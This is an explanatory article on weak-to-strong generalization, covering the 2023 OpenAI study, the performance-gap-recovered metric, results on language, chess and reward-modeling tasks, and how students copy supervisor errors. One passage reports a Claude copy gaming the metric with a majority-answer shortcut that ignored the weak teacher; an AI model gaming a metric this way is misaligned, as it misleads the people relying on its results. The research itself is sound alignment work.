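# Whether larger student models generalize past the errors of their weak supervisors

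## How a small model is used to supervise a larger one

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large model trains on the answers of a smaller, less accurate model and becomes more accurate than the smaller model. In experiments, a small language model, the weak supervisor, labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. A larger language model, the student, then trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The student may learn to reproduce its supervisor's answers, errors included, or it may learn the task that the labels approximate and correctly answer some of the questions its supervisor got wrong.

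Suppose a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative mislabels sarcastic praise as positive. A larger student model is trained to match those labels, so training penalizes it when it reads the sarcasm correctly. The student might still learn to classify these reviews correctly because of its earlier training. A model that has processed a vast amount of text probably already represents sarcasm internally, and the supervisor's labels, most of them correct, may be enough to indicate that the task is to judge sentiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) based their hope on this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI study that founded this line of work. The supervisor would then only need to draw out a capability the student already has.

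OpenAI took up the question because it was worried about human supervision. Developers shape chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behavior and training reinforces what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), said humans would be "weak supervisors" relative to such a model. Nobody in 2023 had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

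Burns and colleagues named two ways in which using a small model in place of a human supervisor may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, mistakes included, because so much of their training text comes from humans. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting the output of small models, so copying the supervisor's mistakes may be a bigger problem with human supervisors than it was in the experiment. Second, the large models' training text contains many examples of humans doing the test tasks well, and those abilities may be easier to draw out than abilities no human has displayed.

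### Training the three models

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long and expensive process in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Finetuning adjusts the base model's weights through a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. Every model in the basic experiment starts as a base model and is then finetuned. The models differ in size and in where their labels come from.

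The experimenters take a dataset with known answers and split it in half. They finetune the small base model on the first half, using the correct labels. The resulting model is the weak supervisor, called "weak" because it is small. It makes errors even though it was trained on correct labels.

The supervisor then labels the second half of the data. It can't label the half it was trained on, because it may have partly memorized those answers, and its labels would overstate its ability. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept all examples about the same passage or question in the same half.

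Next, the experimenters finetune the large base model on the second half, using the supervisor's labels in place of the correct ones. This is called naive finetuning if they use only the ordinary training loss. The resulting model is the student.

Finally, they finetune a fresh copy of the same large base model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on this task with good supervision. Without this estimate, nobody could tell whether the errors of a student that scored 75% came from the bad labels or from the limits of the large model itself.

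The experimenters then score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against correct answers on a test set that none of them trained on. Nobody would have those answers in the situation that motivates the research, but the experimenters need them to find out what the student learned.

Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on three kinds of task, and the labels took a slightly different form in each.

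The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. The team turned all of them into yes-or-no problems. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to mark as correct or incorrect. They also balanced the two classes, so that random guessing scores 50%. The weak labels here were soft, meaning that they were probabilities (say, 0.8 that the answer is correct) instead of just a yes or no, so they carried some information about how sure the supervisor was.

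In the second task, chess puzzles, the model gets the moves leading up to a position and must produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student, and the test set had 5,000. The student received hard labels, meaning only the move the supervisor rated most likely for each puzzle, without the supervisor's probabilities.

The third was reward modeling. A reward model is the component of RLHF that takes over from the human raters. It reads a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a number, which should be higher for replies that people prefer. To compare two replies with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the study converted the difference into a probability that the second is better:

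P(second reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead for the second reply gives about 0.73. These probabilities served as soft labels for the student. The data were human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. The study measured only how often a reward model picked the reply people had preferred, and did not train a chatbot against that model.

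Finetuning for too long can hurt a model, so experimenters often track its score on a separate validation set and stop at the best point. Burns and colleagues did this for the language tasks, but they scored the student against weak labels rather than correct ones to guard against leaking correct answers. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, followed the same rule in a later replication. It used correct labels to train the supervisor and run the final test, and weak labels for every step in between that involved the student.

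### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It expresses the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the largest gain one could reasonably expect:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that scored 60% would have a PGR of 0, and one that scored 90% would have a PGR of 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. A student can also beat the ceiling model and have a PGR above 1, because the ceiling is the result of another training run, not a mathematical maximum.

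Because PGR is a ratio, it can fall even when accuracy rises, as it did in a side experiment with image classifiers by Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The students were simple classifiers built on two newer vision networks that had learned from unlabeled images. The student built on the less capable network reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 0.58. The student built on the more capable network reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 0.42. A PGR that falls as students grow therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the larger students are less accurate, since their ceilings may be rising faster than their scores.

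The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap is narrow. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5. On a test set of 5,000 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which would be enough to shift PGR by about 0.35. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across datasets, which limits the effect of a few extreme ratios.

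A high PGR also does not prove that the student learned anything from its supervisor. PGR is calculated from only three accuracies, and a shortcut in the data can raise the student's accuracy just as real generalization can. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic, another AI developer, had copies of its Claude model search for training methods that raise PGR. On a set of math problems, one copy found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer without using the weak teacher at all. Anthropic noticed this and disqualified the entry.

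### Why perfect imitation scores zero

If the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on every test question, their accuracies are equal. The numerator of the formula is therefore zero, and so is PGR, however capable the large model is.

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 does not show that a student has copied its supervisor's errors. If the supervisor scores 60%, a student that misses a different 40% of the questions also scores 60%, and its PGR is also 0. The two cases can be told apart by measuring agreement, which is how often the student and supervisor give the same answer.

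Imitation is also what naive finetuning literally asks for. The usual training loss for a yes-or-no task is cross-entropy. If the weak label gives probability *q* to "yes" and the student gives probability *p*, the loss on that example is

L = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *p* = *q*, so the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's probability exactly. The correct answer does not appear in the expression. If the correct answer is "yes" and the supervisor gave it a probability of 0.2, the student minimizes the loss by also giving it 0.2.

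With unlimited training data, every kind of example the supervisor gets wrong would recur with the same wrong label, and each departure from the supervisor's answer would increase the student's loss. A student large enough to represent the supervisor's behavior, and trained until its loss could fall no further, would end up copying the supervisor. Burns and colleagues also concluded that naive finetuning with infinite data should give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

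Real training runs stop far short of that. The students in the 2023 study made two passes over the data on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modeling, with a limited number of examples in each case. In such a short run, what a student learns depends heavily on what its pretraining has made easy to learn. If the intended task is easier to learn than the supervisor's particular pattern of mistakes, the student may learn the task first. Any positive PGR under naive finetuning therefore comes from a student that has not completely matched its training labels and differs from them in ways that improve its performance. This makes the result depend partly on the amount of data and the length of training.

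### The models of the 2023 study

Burns and colleagues used a series of base models from the GPT-4 family, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest was GPT-4 itself, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and pretraining it took roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The study also used pretraining computation to measure the supervisor-student gap, the difference in size between the two models in a pair.

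In the study, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model of about GPT-2's size from the new series, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. The study also did not use the released GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Using one series makes the comparisons cleaner, because a GPT-2-level supervisor and a GPT-4 student differ in scale but not in the text they learned from. The headline result for reward modeling used a smaller, "3.5-level" student.

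While developing their methods, the researchers checked students against correct answers many times, which risked favoring methods that happened to suit the particular models and datasets they were using. To reduce this risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of the development work, and tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets. How much students recovered varied a great deal between language, chess and reward modeling. For the language tasks at least, the precaution makes it less likely that the results are an artifact of tuning.

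Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly. The smaller models were internal to OpenAI, the ChatGPT comparison data are proprietary, and the charts identify the language datasets only by number. OpenAI did release code, and other groups have since run the same procedure on models that anyone can download. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's 2026 experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. They wanted a substantial performance gap between the two, a supervisor that beats random guessing, and finetuning runs of under two hours. They kept separate training data for the two models, as the 2023 study did, and added a second held-out test set from different sources to see whether a student's gains carry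 over to unfamiliar material. But the supervisor is a chat model from an older Qwen generation than the student, so the two differ in training as well as size, a complication that the GPT-4 series avoided.

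## How recovered performance changes with student size on language, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues ran naive finetuning on many pairs of models. The supervisors used between about a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the students for language and chess went up to GPT-4. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the performance gap (a higher PGR) on the language datasets and less on chess puzzles. On reward modeling, students of nearly every size recovered about a tenth of the gap. Almost every student beat its supervisor, though sometimes only barely, and Burns and colleagues remarked that it wasn't obvious why naive finetuning should achieve even that.

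### Language datasets

Most of the 22 language datasets are standard benchmarks. In one, the model answers simple science questions. In another, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in a third, whether a film review is positive. Four come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. In one of those, the model reads a short scenario and judges whether the excuse that follows is valid.

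Burns and colleagues first turned text generators into classifiers. A base model's final layer scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They replaced it with a layer that has two outputs, initialized with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1". To balance the classes, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each multiple-choice question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped some of its examples at random. They then trained each student for two passes over its soft labels, with early stopping on the weak labels.

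The performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with both student size and supervisor size. It stayed above 0.2 even when a very weak supervisor labeled data for a student with many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students, it was often above 0.5.

The ceiling usually rises with student size, so PGR rises only if the student's lead over its supervisor grows proportionally faster than the ceiling's lead does. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. A small student with a ceiling of 75% needs to score 64.5% to reach a PGR of 0.3, while a large student with a ceiling of 90% needs 75% to reach 0.5. The ceiling's lead doubles, from 15 points to 30, but the student's lead has to more than triple, from 4.5 points to 15.

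The size gap between supervisor and student therefore doesn't predict PGR on language tasks by itself. PGR rose when the student grew and fell when the supervisor shrank, although both changes widen the gap. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar pattern in preference training. A student with seven billion parameters gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. A larger student also gained more than a smaller one, but its supervisor was larger too.

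Burns and colleagues gave two easily confused figures for naive finetuning on language. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, but the median PGR was only about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The lower figure fits the trend, since PGR falls as the supervisor shrinks. However, it is unclear how much the two supervisors differ in size. Burns and colleagues reported a PGR of nearly 0.8 for both descriptions after adding the auxiliary confidence loss, so the two may refer to neighboring supervisor-student pairs or even the same pair. The 0.25 figure is safer to cite for an extreme gap, because it specifies the pair and is explicitly a median.

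Burns and colleagues previewed the result in a talk shortly before publication, using one representative language dataset. The GPT-2-level supervisor got a little over 60% of the answers right. GPT-4, trained on that supervisor's labels, did significantly better but still fell well short of its ceiling. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues made the stronger claim that a GPT-2-level supervisor could bring out performance close to GPT-3.5's. That result came from a method that encourages the student to be more confident, and naive finetuning did not get as far.

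### Limits of the language evidence

The language trends are medians across datasets, and a median of ratios can be quite different from the ratio of the medians. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on each of three datasets. The results might look like this:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 60% | 62% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Dataset B | 60% | 65% | 90% | 0.17 |
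| Dataset C | 60% | 80% | 85% | 0.80 |
| Median of each column | 60% | 65% | 85% | 0.50 |

The median PGR is 0.5, but calculating PGR from the median accuracies gives (65 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.2. A reader therefore can't work out the median PGR from a chart of median accuracies.

Both methods are acceptable, but the median of the ratios gives dataset A, where the gap was only four points, as much weight as dataset B, where it was thirty. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a study of how to read what a model knows from its internal state, instead calculates PGR by averaging the scores first and then dividing. This guards against the unstable ratios that narrow gaps produce.

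Some of the 22 datasets have only a small gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the strong ceiling. In the 2024 conference version of the study, Burns and colleagues plotted one dataset on an accuracy scale that runs only from 80% to 90%. The gap on that scale can't exceed ten points, so each point of student accuracy changes PGR by at least 0.1.

The charts don't name the datasets, which makes it hard to see how individual tasks affect the median. If large students do badly on one dataset, a reader can't tell whether it tests moral judgment or grammar. Readers also can't check whether results on the four ETHICS datasets rise and fall together. If they do, the median counts one kind of task four times among its 22 datasets.

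Another problem is that on some datasets, the ceiling model's accuracy eventually drops as the model grows, even though it is trained on correct labels. This pattern, called inverse scaling, can raise PGR even when the student has not improved. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student stays at 70% and the ceiling falls from 85% to 80%, PGR rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

PGR becomes meaningless when the ceiling falls below the supervisor. With a supervisor at 70%, a ceiling at 68% and a student at 69%, the formula gives (−1) / (−2) = 0.5, which looks respectable even though the student is worse than its supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and prints a dash instead, as it does on two of its four datasets for one pair of models. Accuracy should therefore be reported alongside PGR, and Burns and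 colleagues plotted both.

None of this casts much doubt on the basic finding that language students tend to beat their supervisors. EleutherAI found consistent gains on 21 language datasets when Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, both open-weight models. But a single pair of models can't confirm the trend with student size, which is the part of the 2023 result that depends most on the medians.

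### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles come from lichess.org. A puzzle may take several moves to finish, but Burns and colleagues scored only the first one. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. In an easy example, rated 695, the solution is a queen capture that gives check. A hard example is rated 2253. Each student made five passes over its 50,000 hard labels, without early stopping.

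The language tasks have yes-or-no answers, so a supervisor that does better than chance gets more than 50% of its labels right. A chess supervisor can do far better than chance and still choose the wrong move in most puzzles, so a "very weak" supervisor can be much less accurate in chess than in language.

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and accuracy barely improved as the student grew. PGR was considerably higher with better supervisors, and could exceed 0.4 when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas in the language setting it rose.

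Weak-to-strong generalization was thus "poor on chess" only when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Reward models almost never recovered even half the share of the gap that chess students could recover when it was small.

Part of the fall with student size is simple arithmetic. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, and students of every size solve 40%. Larger models do better when they train on correct moves, so the ceiling rises:

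| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 30% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Larger student | 30% | 40% | 80% | 0.2 |

The two students are equally good at chess, but the larger one falls further short of what it could do. It would need to solve 55% of the puzzles to keep a PGR of 0.5. If it improved to 45%, its PGR would still drop to 0.3. This happened with the image classifiers described earlier, whose accuracy rose while their PGR fell.

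The drop matters for OpenAI's purpose, which was to bring out everything the large model can do. In the example, the ability that the weak labels fail to bring out grows from 10 points to 40. Someone who only needs a better chess model than the supervisor still loses nothing by using the larger student.

The rising ceiling may not fully explain the chess results. Burns and colleagues described the accuracy curves as concave, meaning that they flatten out as students grow, and raised the possibility of inverse scaling. That would mean some of the largest students were worse at the puzzles than smaller students of the same supervisor. Some strong students with much weaker supervisors also did worse than the same-sized base model without finetuning.

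Sampling error is unlikely to explain the near-zero results at large gaps. With 5,000 test puzzles, the standard error is about 0.7 points. That is 0.014 in PGR if the supervisor and the ceiling are 50 points apart, but 0.14 if they are 5 points apart. So when two models are similar in both size and accuracy, the high chess PGRs are less certain than the low ones at large gaps.

### Reward modeling

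To train reward models on the ChatGPT comparison data, Burns and colleagues replaced each base model's last layer with one that outputs a single score. The model scores the two replies in each comparison in separate runs. Students trained on each comparison once, without early stopping.

PGR was usually about 0.1. Even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, it almost never went above 0.2, and it did not improve with student size.

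These are tiny gains in accuracy. Burns and colleagues plotted the reward-modeling results on a scale from 60% to 72%, so the gap between a supervisor and its ceiling can't be more than 12 points, and a PGR of 0.1 is worth at most 1.2 points. If a supervisor picks the preferred reply 62% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, a student with a PGR of 0.1 picks it 62.8% of the time.

Accuracy can rise slightly with student size even when PGR stays constant. If the supervisor stays at 62% and PGR at 0.1 while the ceiling rises from 66% to 70%, the student's accuracy rises from 62.4% to 62.8%. This gain is a tenth of the four points that the larger model would have gained over the smaller one if both had been trained on correct labels.

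Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to the problem that motivated the study, because reward models stand in for human raters in RLHF. In the December 2023 version, Burns and colleagues listed among their main findings that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. In the same list in the 2024 conference version, they wrote "may" instead. The softer wording suits the evidence better, because the experiment did not test RLHF with human raters. It measured how well reward models predict human choices after learning from a small model, and a low score on that is only a warning about RLHF.

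The problem has persisted since the GPT-4 models. In its 2026 experiment on chat preferences, math and coding, Anthropic hand-tuned five existing methods for comparison, and most reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

### How far the three tasks can be compared

It is tempting to conclude that language is easy for weak-to-strong generalization, chess harder and reward modeling hardest. But the tasks were not the only thing that changed between the three experiments:

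| | Language | Chess | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Yes or no | A move | A score for each reply |
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |
| Student in the headline result | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 3.5-level |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays near 0.1 |

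These settings come from the study's appendix. Burns and colleagues did not report that the settings confound the comparison; that is an inference from the appendix. When a reward model recovers less than a language classifier, the reason could be the task or the training.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues estimated the most that early stopping could help by using the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have, to choose when to stop. This raised PGR by about 0.15 over training to the end and by about 0.10 over using weak labels to choose when to stop, so stopping on weak labels added roughly 0.05. On reward modeling, even using the correct answers typically added only about 0.05, so a different stopping rule would not have brought its PGR anywhere near the best language results.

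Label type can't explain that difference either, because both tasks used soft labels. It might matter for chess, where the labels gave the supervisor's chosen move but not the probability it assigned to that move.

The effect of the number of passes is harder to judge. More passes give a student more opportunity to fit the errors in the weak labels, which should lower PGR. That could have hurt the chess students, which trained for five passes. But this explanation doesn't fit reward modeling, which had the lowest typical PGR after a single pass, although one pass over a large set of comparisons can involve more training than two passes over a small dataset. A cleaner test would be to turn the chess puzzles into yes-or-no questions about candidate moves and train students on them exactly as on the language datasets.

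The size trends within each task are more reliable, since students of different sizes trained under the same rules, but those rules may still favor some sizes over others. On reward modeling, Burns and colleagues found that students close to their supervisor in size usually kept improving until the end of training, while much larger students often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of the single pass. A fixed training length therefore hurts the largest students most. The chess students trained for five full passes without early stopping, so training length may account for some of the decline with student size. Burns and colleagues published training curves for language and reward modeling but not for chess, so the size of this effect on chess is unknown.

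## Whether larger students copy their supervisor's mistakes

In reward modeling, students much larger than their supervisors often got worse before the end of training. They may have first learned which replies people prefer and then learned the supervisor's mistakes about those preferences. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, but measuring how often the student and supervisor agree can help.

### Agreement where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong

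A good student should agree with its supervisor's correct answers but not its wrong ones, so it helps to measure agreement separately for each. Let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy, *a_c* the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives, and *a_w* the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student also gives.

On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, since there is only one other answer to give. The student therefore scores a point by agreeing with a correct answer or by disagreeing with a wrong one:

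student accuracy = *w*·*a_c* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a_w*)

agreement = *w*·*a_c* + (1 − *w*)·*a_w*

The first term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

accuracy − agreement = (1 − *w*)(1 − 2*a_w*)

For any supervisor that makes mistakes, 1 − *w* is positive, so the sign depends only on *a_w*. A student that repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes matches the supervisor's labels better than the true ones, and one that repeats fewer than half matches the true labels better.

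Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the strong ceiling is 90%. Two students might compare like this:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's correct answers repeated (*a_c*) | 90% | 92% |
| Supervisor's wrong answers repeated (*a_w*) | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| Agreement | 81.0% | 76.4% |
| PGR | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Out of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 300 wrong. Student A corrects 120 of those mistakes but gets 70 questions wrong that the supervisor got right, for a net gain of 50. Student B corrects 180 and gets 56 wrong that the supervisor got right, for a net gain of 124. Most of B's advantage over A comes from the questions the supervisor got wrong, even though there are fewer of these than questions it got right.

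A student can have a low *a_w* and still perform poorly. One that guesses at random repeats only half of the supervisor's mistakes and half of its correct answers, and scores 50%.

The algebra changes for chess, because a student that avoids the supervisor's wrong move can still play a different wrong move. If *r* is the share of the supervisor's failed puzzles that the student solves, the student's accuracy is *w*·*a_c* + (1 − *w*)·*r*. The value of *r* can't exceed 1 − *a_w*, but it may be much lower, so a student can stop copying the supervisor's wrong moves without solving any more puzzles.

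### Agreement in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues measured agreement on the test set, so a high figure can't come from a student memorizing the labels of particular examples.

Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor under naive finetuning was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, for all three tasks and every model size. If the supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, the two models can share correct answers on at most 70%, so 81% agreement means they share wrong answers on at least 11%. Student A shares wrong answers on 18% because it also rejects some of the supervisor's correct answers.

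On yes-or-no tasks, agreement above the supervisor's accuracy also means that the two models' errors are related. If the errors were independent, agreement couldn't exceed the supervisor's accuracy as long as the supervisor did better than chance. For example, a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student with 75% would agree on only 60% of the questions (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25).

Burns and colleagues found that, on language and reward modeling, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. They had expected larger students to imitate the supervisor better, because those students have more capacity and training rewards them for matching it. For chess, they reported only overall agreement with the supervisor, which also fell as student size increased. This is weaker evidence about copied mistakes, because overall agreement combines the puzzles the supervisor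 solved with those it failed.

Measuring cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers showed the same trend. Larger students' probabilities were further from the supervisor's, so the result doesn't depend on a few answers that fell just to one side of 50%.

The study is inconsistent about how long these students trained. Its main text says the trend appeared without early stopping, but its appendix says the language students stopped early based on the weak labels. The discrepancy probably matters little for the trend, because stopping this way picks the point where a student agrees most with its supervisor on the validation questions.

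Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may simply have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when finetuning data is limited. They pointed to a similar result in knowledge distillation, in which one model, usually a smaller one, trains on another's predictions. By their account, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, and Furlanello and colleagues (2018) found that models fit each other's predictions surprisingly poorly, even with enough capacity to do better. Furlanello and colleagues' students started from random weights and also had access to correct labels, so knowledge from pretraining can't explain their difficulty.

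The distillation results make it less surprising that students of any size fail to imitate their supervisor perfectly, but don't explain why larger students would imitate it less closely than smaller ones.

Repeating fewer mistakes also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, as reward modeling shows. Larger students there repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, yet their PGR stayed near 0.1. To see how this can happen, suppose the supervisor picks the preferred reply 62% of the time and two students each do so 62.8% of the time:

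| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated | 80% | 70% |
| Mistakes corrected, as a share of all comparisons | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers spoiled, as a share of all comparisons | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Net gain over the supervisor | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

The larger student corrects more of its supervisor's mistakes, but it makes almost as many new ones. Similarly, when Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, the students became worse at predicting the supervisor's labels, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

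### Overfitting to the supervisor during training

Burns and colleagues argued that some reward-modeling students got worse because they were overfitting to their supervisor, learning patterns in its errors that carried over to new comparisons. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned the details of its training examples at the expense of its performance on new ones, and it often happens when training repeats the same examples many times. The reward-modeling students saw each comparison only once, so repetition can't explain why some of them got worse.

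Language students overfitted too, and on both tasks the problem appeared mainly when the supervisor-student gap was large.

Accuracy could also fall because finetuning damages useful knowledge from pretraining, so the accuracy curves alone don't prove that the students were learning the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore also tracked how often the student and supervisor agreed during training on three language datasets. With labels from a real weak supervisor, the students often generalized at first and then learned the supervisor's errors. This is better evidence of imitation than the drop in accuracy, although it comes from only a few datasets.

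Larger students overfit more to their supervisors but repeat fewer of their mistakes. Both can be true because the first describes a change during training and the second compares students at the end of it. For example, a large student might repeat 40% of the supervisor's mistakes halfway through training and 50% at the end, while a small student repeats 70% throughout.

EleutherAI compared this process to Bayesian updating. A pretrained student starts with something like a strong prior in favor of the intended task. But the weak labels are better evidence of how the supervisor labels than of the truth, since the supervisor produced them. With enough labels, this evidence can outweigh the prior.

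Theoretical work has found the same order of learning in simpler models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows that a student with abundant data fits every correctly labeled training example and none of the mislabeled ones if training stops early enough, so *a_c* is 1 and *a_w* is 0 on the training set. With less data, early stopping isn't strictly necessary, and a student that fits all of its weak labels can have either low or high test error.

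The amount of data can matter even when every model trains to completion. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a teacher and student that both use linear regression, with the student learning only from the teacher's predictions. The student beats the teacher only when the number of predictions is in an intermediate range, because it has too little to learn from below that range and inherits the teacher's noise above it. This result supports the claim that more weak labels can hurt, but linear regression has no pretraining, so the result can't explain why a pretrained student would favor the truth.

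### What stopping at the right moment would gain

Burns and colleagues estimate that using correct answers to stop each student at its best point would raise PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling and 0.15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. Compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop, it raised PGR on language tasks by about 0.10 across all supervisor-student pairs and about 0.15 across pairs with a large gap. This fits the finding that overfitting is worse when the gap is large.

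Agreement with the weak labels is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it rises whether the student learns more of the supervisor's correct answers or more of its mistakes. If Student A is less accurate than Student B but agrees with the supervisor more, a rule based on weak labels would select A.

These gains may be somewhat too high. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that picking the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements tends to select one that noise has raised. This matters most for reward modeling, where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is at most 12 points. A PGR gain of 0.05 there is worth at most 0.6 points of accuracy, and noise could account for part of that. On a language task with a 25-point gap, a PGR gain of 0.15 is worth 3.75 points, which is harder to attribute to noise.

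Since a real supervisor wouldn't have those correct answers, researchers have looked for other ways to limit overfitting, with mixed results:

- Burns and colleagues tried standard techniques that restrain how a model fits its training data, including stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank adaptation (which limits how finetuning can change the weights). They found no significant improvement.
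- They also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when only about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were.
- EleutherAI used a trained student to relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. If the first student had beaten its supervisor, a copy that imitated it perfectly would do no worse than it did. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
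- *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) combines filtering with relabeling. The student first trains on questions that the supervisor answers consistently. It then labels the questions that the filter removed, and a second filter keeps the more reliable of these labels.

The combined method addresses a weakness of simple filtering, which throws away the questions that are hardest for the supervisor. A student trained only on the remaining questions gets cleaner labels but less practice on the kind of question where it could improve on its supervisor.

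The auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards a student for making confident predictions of its own, reduced both overfitting and how often the student repeated its supervisor's mistakes on language tasks.

### Shared mistakes without imitation

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without having learned it from the supervisor. For example, a small model might misclassify a sarcastic film review, and so might a large model trained on correct labels. On a yes-or-no task, both would then give the same wrong answer, and *a_w* would count it as a shared mistake.

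Language models often make the same mistakes even when no experiment has trained one on the other's labels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Some of the models were related, which accounts for some of the overlap, but almost every pair agreed more often than chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on a legal benchmark, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

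These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *a_w*. They do show that many models give the same wrong answer to some questions, which makes a shared mistake weak evidence that the student copied its supervisor.

A fair test compares the student with a ceiling model, which is the same large model trained on correct labels. If the ceiling model repeats 50% of the supervisor's mistakes and the student repeats 60%, only the extra 10 points can be attributed to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues reported how often students trained with and without the confidence loss agreed with the supervisor, but they gave no such figure for the ceiling model.

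We can estimate the baseline from results that Goel, Strüber and colleagues published in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They paired four supervisors of roughly one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and tested all 12 pairs on 15 of the language datasets from the 2023 study. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of test questions and the ceiling models on 86.3%. At least one was right on 89.2%, so both were wrong on 10.8%.

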